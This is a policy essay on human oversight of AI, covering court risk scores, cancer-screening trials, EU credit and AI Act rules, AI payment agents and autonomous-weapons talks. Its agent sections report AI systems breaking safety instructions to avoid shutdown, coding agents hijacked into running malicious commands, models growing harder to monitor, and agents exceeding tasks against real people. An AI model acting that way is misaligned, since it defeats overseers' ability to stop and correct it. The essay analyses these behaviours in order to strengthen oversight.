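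The accuracy of bail decisions is hard to measure because some mistakes are invisible. The court finds out if a released defendant fails to appear, but nobody learns whether a jailed defendant would have come back.

Virginia gives judges a risk score when they sentence people for certain nonviolent felonies. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that the scores led judges to give longer sentences to people who scored high and shorter ones to people who scored low. But they found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

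Age explains part of this. Young people reoffend more often, so youth raises the score, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they think young people are less to blame. An auditor who counted every departure from the score as a mistake would have counted this leniency as an error, even though the judges were applying a principle that the software did not include. The ability to apply such principles is a good reason to have judges, but it also makes their performance harder to assess.

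A defendant who wants to challenge a score may also be unable to see how it was calculated. Eric Loomis was sentenced to six years in prison by a Wisconsin judge who had seen his score from COMPAS, a commercial program with a secret formula. He argued that he could not contest a calculation he wasn't allowed to see. In 2016 the state's supreme court upheld the sentence, partly because he could check the information that went into the program and the judge had other grounds for the sentence. The court also required that judges receive written warnings about the program's limits, but these don't explain the score to the defendant.

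### Mammograms and colonoscopies

The best evidence for combining people and AI comes from a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women. For half the women, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard practice in much of Europe. For the other half, software first gave each mammogram a risk score, then one radiologist read those with lower scores and two read those with the highest.

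Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening found 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group, and the AI group did not have more false alarms. Interim results had shown that the AI arrangement also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

Each of the two percentages is the share of cancers that screening found, out of a total that also includes those doctors diagnosed between screenings. Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other group, while doctors diagnosed 82 and 93 between screenings. Screening with AI therefore found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer were diagnosed between screenings, a 12% difference that could be due to chance. The next screening would probably have caught some of the extra cancers, and finding them sooner is a benefit if earlier treatment helps. Others may have grown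 so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman.

Even so, this result is better than what either American court got from its risk scores. The software mostly determined how much human attention a mammogram received, and radiologists still decided which women to call back.

Other studies show that people make more mistakes when the software is wrong. In a 2023 study, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some of them deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists got about 82% of the cases right when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions more often than not.

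This is consistent with the Swedish trial, because a clinic can find more cancers overall with software and still miss most of those the software misses. But it means a hospital shouldn't count on its radiologists to catch a faulty program's errors.

Doctors may also lose the skill they need to notice a fault. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that had started using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. Before the clinics introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Within months of its introduction, they found one in only 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the drop.

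Doctors need unaided skill even if the AI is always on, just as pilots need to be able to land by hand even if they never have to. Oversight mostly requires competence in the rare cases when the AI is wrong, and doctors get little practice at those if the AI is right in every case they see.

### Credit scores before the EU's highest court

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing. A company might try to avoid the rule by having an employee formally approve the automated result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered whether something similar had happened in Germany.

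A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it a poor assessment of her. She asked SCHUFA for her data. According to the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the agency told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to the woman, and the bank could not explain it because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates scores.

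The ruling did not ban credit scores. Article 22 allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorizes with suitable safeguards, or that the person has explicitly agreed to, and the CJEU left it to the German court to check whether German law met the conditions. The ruling is useful for Guterres's purposes because the judges looked at what lenders did with the score, regardless of who formally made the final decision.

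But agreement in "almost all cases" is a poor test of oversight on its own. If a score is right 95% of the time, a perfect reviewer will agree with it 95% of the time, and a lazy reviewer who approves everything will agree 100% of the time. To tell them apart, somebody has to look at the cases where the score was wrong.

The second ruling concerned explanations. An Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a summary of the judgment, says that she is entitled to know which of her data the firm used and how, in terms that let her understand and challenge the result. A copy of the algorithm isn't enough. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* adds that a step-by-step description of the procedure is also not enough if an ordinary person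 cannot follow it.

The court suggested that the firm might tell the nurse how far different data would have changed the outcome. If she learns that she would have got the loan with €300 more in monthly income, she knows what to dispute or change. She still doesn't know whether €300 is a sensible requirement, so this kind of explanation helps her more against a wrong entry in her file than against a bad model.

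The CJEU was also stricter about secrecy than the Wisconsin court. A firm that claims a trade secret has to show the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the firm's interest against the customer's. A national law may not automatically deny access to trade secrets.

These protections could still change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups that opposes the proposal, says it would turn Article 22 from a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. A lender could then call an automated decision necessary even if an employee could have made it. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a later draft by the member states dropped this change. The wider package was still going through the Council and the European Parliament in July 2026, and in *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer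 break. Your rights are not* (2026), EDRi urged readers to keep watching it.

### Article 14 and its new dates

The EU has also written a direct requirement for oversight, in Article 14 of its AI Act. It covers high-risk AI systems, including those for assessing people's credit, and it obliges their makers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people in charge must be able to:

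- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar

Article 14 does well at providing the information and authority a reviewer needs, and a separate article requires the organization that uses the system to choose reviewers with the necessary competence and training. Neither article specifies how much time a reviewer should have, and Article 14's only remedy for automation bias is for reviewers to be aware of it. A warning that people trust machines too much would probably not have helped the radiologists in the mammogram experiment much.

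The journal article *Automation bias in the AI Act* also criticizes the law for putting the duty to enable awareness of automation bias mainly on the provider, the company that supplies the system, and for not adequately addressing design and context as causes of the bias. A software company can put a warning on the screen, but the bank decides whether its officers have five or thirty minutes to review each loan.

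Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. However, police, border and asylum authorities, which can do a misidentified person the most harm, are exempt where this requirement is deemed disproportionate under the law.

None of this applies yet. The requirements for most high-risk uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU published a postponement a week earlier. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Article 14 applies from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III. These include software that helps judges apply the law and, according to the National Law Review, credit assessment and law enforcement. Article 14 applies from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules,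 such as medical devices.

The regulation's stated reason for the delay is that the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It also exempts systems already on the market before those dates unless their makers significantly change the design. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A private bank has no such deadline, so it could keep an old scoring program indefinitely without meeting Article 14, and would have a reason not to improve it.

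### When a reviewer adds errors

All these rules assume that a human reviewer makes decisions better. An invented example shows when this is false.

Suppose a bank's AI makes 10,000 loan decisions and gets 500 of them wrong. Loan officers review every decision and catch 30% of the errors, which is 150. That 30% is between the rates at which the inexperienced and the very experienced radiologists resisted a wrong suggestion. But the officers also overturn 2% of the 9,500 correct decisions, which adds 190 errors. The bank ends up with 500 − 150 + 190 = 540 errors, 40 more than without the review.

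The general rule needs three letters:

- e is the share of the AI's decisions that are wrong (here 0.05)
- d is the share of those errors that the reviewers detect and correct (0.30)
- f is the share of the AI's correct decisions that the reviewers wrongly overturn (0.02)

In N decisions, the reviewers remove d × e × N errors and add f × (1 − e) × N new ones. Dividing both by N shows that review reduces the number of errors only if

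d × e > f × (1 − e)

In the example, the left side is 0.015 and the right side is 0.019. To break even, the officers would have to catch 38% of the errors, or overturn fewer than about 1.6% of the correct decisions. More than half of the decisions they overturn have to be wrong, but here only 150 out of 340, or 44%, were.

| What the officers review | Errors without review | Errors caught | Errors added | Errors with review |
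|---|---|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 500 | 150 | 190 | 540 |
| All decisions, overturning only 1% of correct ones | 500 | 150 | 95 | 445 |
| Only the 1,000 least certain, which contain 300 errors | 500 | 90 | 14 | 424 |
| All decisions of a better AI | 100 | 30 | 198 | 268 |

The last row is the awkward one for Guterres. As AI gets better, reviewers have fewer errors to catch and more correct decisions to overrule by mistake. With f at 2%, even an officer who caught every error would introduce more errors than they corrected once the AI's error rate fell below about 1.96%. Reviewers of a very accurate system therefore have to be extremely reluctant to overrule it, which is hard to ask of people who are also told to resist automation bias.

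In the third row, officers with the same skill as before do far better by reviewing only the doubtful tenth of the decisions, and they could spend ten times as long on each. This works only if the AI tends to be uncertain when it is wrong, because officers wouldn't review an error it made with full confidence. A right to challenge decisions helps catch some of those errors, since people the bank has wrongly refused have a reason to complain. People who got a loan they can't repay usually don't complain until later.

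The example counts all errors equally, though some are worse than others. If a caught error is on average twice as serious as an added one, the officers' 150 good interventions outweigh the 190 bad ones. The bank and the nurse may disagree about which errors are worse. The example also assumes that the officers are pursuing the goal the software was designed for. Virginia's judges were not, and some of their apparent errors were acts of mercy.

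The Panel reached a similar conclusion about AI agents, though without calculations. The United Nations' report says that a human reviewer, whether at the end of a workflow or at every step, "does not automatically improve outcomes". It recommends using people for tasks that are highly uncertain or depend heavily on context or ethical judgment, and for work that software can't yet verify. Guterres's demand for oversight of every high-stakes decision is broader, but the two are compatible if "oversight" can mean setting the rules for a decision and checking samples instead of reading each file.

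### Can oversight excuse a bad system?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, raised a more basic objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 such policies. He argued that people mostly cannot do what these policies require, and that the policies therefore legitimize faulty and controversial systems. An agency that would otherwise have to abandon an unreliable program can keep it by adding a reviewer, who takes the blame when something goes wrong.

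The numbers above support the first half of his argument. When its officers catch 30% of errors, the bank could truthfully advertise that a trained person checks every loan, even though the checks make things worse. One practitioner says in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about the AI once somebody is overseeing it.

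The second half depends on what would happen without the requirement. Some agencies would drop a bad program if they couldn't assign a person to oversee it, but others would run it without one. For a defendant facing an agency that would do that, a mediocre reviewer who at least listens may be better than nobody. Green's own proposal allows for this, because it keeps human oversight where agencies can justify it. They would first have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all, and then produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve it.

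Such proof is scarce. The Panel reports that human oversight is not yet a measurable requirement with concrete expectations about when people should step in, whether they can reverse a decision and who is accountable. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists several countries besides the EU that require it anyway, namely Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa, though their rules are less specific. Checking that somebody would press a stop button is much harder than checking that the button exists, and the paper warns that ordinary compliance tests can't easily handle such a requirement.

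### Who answers for an approved mistake

In the example, the officers approved 350 of the AI's errors. If the nurse's refusal was one of them, she could blame the officer who signed it, the bank that bought the software, or the company that made it.

In his Geneva speech, Guterres said that humans must decide "and answer", which seems to make the person who decides accountable. He also said that companies must accept responsibility equal to their power, and that nobody should get away with saying "the algorithm did it" when AI harms a child. These statements are consistent only if more than one party can be accountable for the same decision.

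The fairest rule is probably to hold responsible whoever could have prevented the error. If the loan officer had the file, the training and half an hour, but didn't read the file, she should answer for it. If she had only five minutes and a manager who discouraged disagreement, the bank should. If the software produced wrong results for a whole category of applicants, such as nurses who work night shifts, and its maker had never tested for this, the maker should answer too, since even a careful bank might not have spotted the pattern.

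In practice, blame tends to fall on the person nearest the machine. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was looking at her phone. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The National Transportation Safety Board also criticized the company for assessing risk inadequately, supervising its drivers poorly and having no way to deal with their "automation complacency". The driver was at fault, but a company should expect a driver's attention to wander when it pays her to watch the road for hours while a computer drives.

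SCHUFA's defense shifted responsibility the other way, to the banks, which could not explain the score. The CJEU treated the score as a decision and so imposed duties on SCHUFA, which had the information. The United Nations' report describes the general problem that many systems are too opaque for courts to hold either their developers or the organizations that use them accountable.

### The people missing from the definition

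Eryk Salvaggio, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, thinks the Panel itself makes accountability harder. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026), he objects to the Preliminary Report's definition of AI, in which AI systems "perceive, learn and act", and compares it with earlier definitions. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, wrote that AI works toward "human-defined objectives" and is designed to have some degree of autonomy. It dropped both phrases in 2023. The EU restored the point about design in its AI Act, but the Panel's definition mentions neither design nor objectives.

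Salvaggio argues that this matters because countries without their own AI researchers may copy the Panel's language into their laws. He finds the same habit elsewhere in the report, where the Panel writes that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", a tendency to flatter users and agree with them. He replies that companies trained the chatbots on human ratings that rewarded agreeable answers, and that executives then released them.

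He is right about that sentence. A regulator who reads that companies rewarded flattery might tell them to stop, while one who reads that chatbots developed a bad habit might look for a way to cope with it. The wording also matters in justice, health care and credit. If a bank's software counts night shifts against an applicant, it does so because somebody chose the data and the target, and approved the result.

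But a definition rarely settles who is responsible. The EU's definition doesn't mention human-defined objectives either, yet the AI Act places most of its duties on the companies that supply AI. Salvaggio also goes too far when he writes that the people responsible are "effectively absent" from the report. The Panel says that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. Salvaggio himself quotes its statement that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm, though he thinks the rest of the report undermines it.

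His alternative is also risky. He insists that developers engineer the behavior the Panel calls emergent, but they don't intend or foresee everything their models do. If the law held developers responsible only for what they had chosen, a company could avoid responsibility by showing that it hadn't foreseen a fault. It would be better to hold a company responsible for releasing a system it didn't understand well enough.

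The Manushya Foundation (2026), a campaign group, made a more political version of the complaint: the report describes the harms in detail but does not identify who profits from them. The Panel could reasonably leave that to campaigners, but it would lose nothing by saying who acted whenever the evidence shows it. Salvaggio points to climate scientists, who report year after year that human activity is warming the planet without giving up their claim to neutrality.

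### What a standard could measure

An inspector could measure oversight with d and f. The simplest method is to mix cases with known answers into the real ones. Airports already do this with software that inserts images of weapons into the X-rays of harmless bags to test whether screeners notice them. A bank could plant wrong recommendations in the same way, if it removed them before they affected any customer.

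The sample has to be large enough. If officers catch 30 of 100 planted errors, their true rate could plausibly be from about 22% to 40%, which includes the 38% they need to break even. If they catch 120 of 400, the range narrows to about 26% to 35%, which is entirely below 38%, so the inspector can conclude that the review fails. Planted correct recommendations would show how often officers overrule the software without good reason.

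Known answers are easiest to find in medicine, because a missed cancer eventually becomes apparent. Lenders could approve a small random sample of the applicants their software would refuse and see who repays. Courts can't release defendants at random to see who commits a crime, so about the best test they can run is a trial like the one in Dane County, which varies only what the judge sees.

A usable standard for the three fields might require an organization to report:

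- the error rate of the AI alone, of people alone and of both together
- the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, and the share of correct recommendations they overturn
- the time a reviewer has for each case, and how many cases they handle in a day
- how well reviewers perform without the AI, tested at regular intervals so that a loss of skill becomes visible
- how many people challenge a decision, how many succeed, and how long it takes to put the mistake right
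- which company or official answers for each type of failure

The figures should cover different groups separately, since a reviewer who catches most errors in office workers' files may miss most errors in night nurses' files. Reviewers should also be able to record when they depart from the software's result for a reason it was not designed to consider, such as a defendant's youth. Otherwise the standard would push judges to follow the software's score even when they have such a reason not to.

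Governments would still have to set the pass marks and decide what happens when an organization fails. The remedy should not always be more reviewers. The bank in the example could cut its errors by sending its officers only the doubtful applications. If no arrangement of people reduces a system's errors to a tolerable level, the organization should stop using it.

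## Human control of AI agents and of weapons

The control Guterres described in New Delhi, in which a person reviews one decision at a time, is poorly suited to AI agents, which may take hundreds of steps before anyone looks. This makes agents harder to supervise than a bank's loan software, which the bank can switch off if it stops trusting it, and which then does nothing more until someone runs it again.

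### An agent that pays the bills

Suppose a large company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads invoices, matches them to orders and sends 1,200 payments an hour, averaging $500 each. A clerk who had to approve every payment would have three seconds for each. If each approval took a minute, the company would need 20 clerks doing nothing else and would gain little from using the agent.

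A clerk who approves each payment would also miss some kinds of harm. The agent might pay every invoice on the day it arrives, weeks before it is due, and leave the company unable to pay its staff. Each payment is correct, so the clerk, who sees one invoice at a time, would not notice the fault in the overall plan.

Small error rates also add up over a long job. If an agent has a 99.9% chance of getting each step right, and the errors are independent, its chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A reviewer who checked 20 of those steps at random would have about a 98% chance of finding no mistakes.

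The agent may also direct other agents. It could have a second one confirm suppliers' bank details and a third update the accounts. If the second gets an account number wrong, the other two will act on it. The last person to decide anything may have been the finance director, who approved the arrangement six months earlier. The Panel had this kind of case in mind when it wrote about harm with no identifiable human in the loop. The Panel adds in the United Nations report that groups of agents may fail to coordinate, come into conflict or collude, and that researchers still understand these risks poorly.

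### Directing, correcting and stopping

The finance director can control the agent without approving its payments. She has to be able to direct it to keep enough money in the account for wages. She also has to be able to correct it, so that if she changes a rule at noon, the agent and its helpers follow the new rule from then on. When she tells it to stop, the payments have to stop.

The speed of the last two matters a lot. Suppose a faulty update sends 2% of the payments to the wrong accounts, which is 24 payments and $12,000 an hour. If nobody notices for eight hours, $96,000 goes to the wrong accounts. If an alarm lets the director stop the agent after half an hour, only $6,000 does. If the company's bank holds every payment for 24 hours, she can notice after eight hours and still cancel all 192 bad payments, but suppliers wait a day longer for their money.

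The hold is the safest of these arrangements because the bank enforces it whatever the agent does, and a spending limit at the bank has the same advantage. But such limits don't suit every job. An agent that defends a computer network against an attack would be useless if its actions took effect a day later.

Stopping an agent can do damage too. If the payment agent halts halfway through, it may have paid some suppliers without recording the payments, and a clerk who takes over may pay them again. Stopping an agent safely therefore requires accurate records and people who still know how to do the job by hand.

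### What the Panel found about control

The Panel's mildest statement is that science can't guarantee that agents will follow their instructions. Bengio told reporters at the launch that the same was true of norms and laws, according to the United Nations transcript. Employers have no guarantee about human employees either, so the lack of one isn't very alarming on its own. But employers have long experience of how employees misbehave, and engineers can calculate the load at which a bridge will fail, while nobody can yet do a comparable calculation for an agent.

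The Panel also writes that people lack reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and that evidence is growing that agents violate instructions. In laboratory tests, some AI systems broke their safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

A program can do this without fearing death. An agent trained to finish tasks can't finish one once it is switched off, so avoiding shutdown helps with almost any goal. Another possible explanation is that models learn from human writing, which contains many stories of people and machines fighting to survive. The laboratory results alone don't settle which explanation is right. Developers would change what they reward to address the first cause, and what the model learns from to address the second.

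An agent can also follow instructions from the wrong person. The Panel cites research in which attackers got widely used coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. If a thief takes over the payment agent, it may follow the thief's instructions perfectly and still be out of the company's control.

### Agents are becoming harder to monitor

Since nobody can read everything an agent does, companies now commonly use another AI model to monitor it and to block an action or alert a person. How well this works depends on the agent's monitorability. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, defines this as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. The institute names financial services as one setting where the stakes are high.

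Overseeing an agent includes monitoring it, auditing the model before its release and investigating incidents afterwards, according to AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which summarizes a report based partly on 25 expert interviews. The payment company would need all three. An audit might reveal a tendency to ignore spending rules, a monitor might catch the first wrong payment, and investigators would have to work out which of the three agents introduced the error.

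In December 2026 the institute concluded that the most advanced models are becoming harder to oversee. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. Pachocki and colleagues at the AI developer OpenAI also expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more intelligent (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, 2026).

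So a working stop button may not be enough for the finance director. If the monitor misses the fault, she will press the button after eight hours instead of half an hour.

### From the laboratory to ordinary use

Researchers who study shutdown build situations in which a model has a reason to resist. Most office work contains no such situation, so these results don't show how often agents misbehave in ordinary work.

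The December findings have similar limits. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on them, notes that the institute gave no figures for how common the behavior is in real use. In some tests, researchers explicitly asked the models for the behavior they were measuring. In another, they used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with the safeguards off, and the model still refused to take part in 64% of runs. The institute judges that monitoring remains useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

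Even a low rate of serious violations can matter, because agents take so many actions. The payment agent would make 2.4 million payments in a year of 250 eight-hour days. If it seriously violated its instructions once in a million payments, the company would see two or three cases a year. The company could probably tolerate that, since each case would involve about $500. The same rate would be a more serious problem for the operator of a power grid.

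Agents have also caused harm outside simulations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a test of hacking skills in which, in a small number of runs, agents went beyond their assigned task and acted against real people. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened its security and had resumed most of its testing by October. The OpenAI incident in the Panel's September brief also took place during an evaluation. These cases show that unwanted behavior isn't confined to simulations, and that a specialist institute can fail to contain agents it is deliberately testing for danger, but they are little evidence of how an agent that pays invoices would behave.

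### Promises to accept shutdown

Some developers say they will build obedience into their models. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the code requires models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

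The ranking is sensible. If the payment agent can't pay a supplier without exceeding its limit, it should leave the invoice unpaid and tell somebody. An agent that puts finishing the task first has a reason to look for a way past the limit.

But the code describes how Microsoft wants its models to behave, and according to the Panel, nobody knows how to guarantee such behavior. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027. The promise will be more credible when outsiders can test the finished models against it and publish how often they fail. Even then, a model that recognizes a test might accept shutdown only during testing.

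Accepting shutdown also raises the question of who may order it. A competitor or a disgruntled employee can halt the company's business if anyone is allowed to stop the payment agent, but if only one director is, no one can stop it while she is unreachable. Companies will have to settle this themselves, much as they already decide who may sign large checks.

A machine that follows orders also does not protect anyone from the person giving them. A dishonest director could use a perfectly controlled agent to steal from her own company. This limit is far more serious in war, because an army can have complete control of its weapons and still use them to kill civilians.

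### The ban Guterres asked for

Neither the New Delhi speech nor the Panel's work covers weapons, but Guterres addressed them at the Security Council in September 2025. Mishra reported in *AI must not decide humanity's fate, UN chief warns Security Council* that Guterres repeated his call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control and asked for a binding agreement by 2026. Guterres also said that people, not machines, must make decisions about nuclear weapons.

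After someone activates it, a lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Whether it is under human control depends on what counts as control. Suppose an officer sends a drone to search ten square kilometers for two hours and destroy any tank it finds. She has chosen the place, the time and the type of target. But she doesn't approve each attack, and if the enemy jams her radio, she can't call the drone back when a school bus enters the area.

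Jamming is also one reason militaries want autonomy, since a drone that needs a person's approval becomes useless when the link fails. They also want weapons that can respond faster than a person can. Some warships carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a sailor would have no time to approve each shot. Few governments want to ban those guns. A workable treaty would probably prohibit some weapons and restrict where and when militaries may use others, and against which targets.

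Guterres's demand for human control is partly about keeping someone in the position of a soldier, who can refuse an order to shoot prisoners and can be tried in court if he obeys. Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that these weapons could be more accurate than frightened soldiers. Some may turn out to be, but accuracy alone doesn't meet this demand.

### What the weapons talks produced

Most of the negotiating has taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. In 2023 its members told a group of government experts to formulate elements of an agreement "without prejudging its nature", meaning they had not agreed whether the result would be a treaty. The Netherlands chaired the group and developed a draft. In September 2025, 42 countries called this draft a sufficient basis for negotiations,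 and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. In Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026), Guterres urges the delegates to move toward negotiating an agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Halfway through the meeting, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters of a binding agreement in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. If all 98 belong to the convention, they make up about three quarters of its members. The figure can't be compared directly with the earlier 70, because a government can want a treaty without liking the Dutch draft.

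Three quarters was not enough, because the convention's members decide by consensus and a few objectors can block the rest. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that the diplomats could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Guterres had asked for a finished treaty by 2026, but by late November the members had not agreed to start negotiating one.

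On 24 November, Guterres told the Security Council that "killer robots must have no place in our future", according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). But he was asking for less than he had a year earlier. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he now called on governments to launch negotiations urgently, whereas he had previously wanted negotiations to conclude. He also warned that connecting AI to the command of nuclear weapons was a recipe for catastrophe.

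Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate it outside the convention. Governments that wanted to ban antipersonnel landmines did this in the 1990s, after talks under the same convention had produced only restrictions. More than 160 countries joined the resulting treaty, but the United States, Russia and China never did. Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it in 2025 because they feared a Russian attack. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could set a standard and put pressure on governments outside it, but it would have the least effect on the countries most likely to build and use such weapons.

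### What Washington and Beijing have said

The United States and China both endorsed some form of human control in November 2026, but mostly not in writing. At a meeting of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain it, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

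Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) notes that this agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) adds that neither side has explained how it would work. Two years earlier, Xi and Joe Biden made a narrower commitment on nuclear weapons, and both governments put it in writing.

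| What they said | Who recorded it | In writing? |
|---|---|---|
| People should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024) | Both governments | Yes |
| AI should stay "always under human control" (2026) | China | Yes, but only in China's account |
| Humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (2026) | Bessent, for the United States | No |

None of these is a treaty. The nuclear commitment is the clearest, because it concerns one decision that a president or a general secretary can keep for himself. The Chinese wording covers all AI and doesn't mention weapons. Bessent's version covers weapons, but "involved" is weaker than "in control", because an officer who sends out a drone is involved in its attack even if he doesn't choose the target.

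Even a written promise that drones will fire only with a person's approval would be hard to check. Inspectors can count missiles, but this restriction can depend on a software setting, which an army can change after the inspectors leave.
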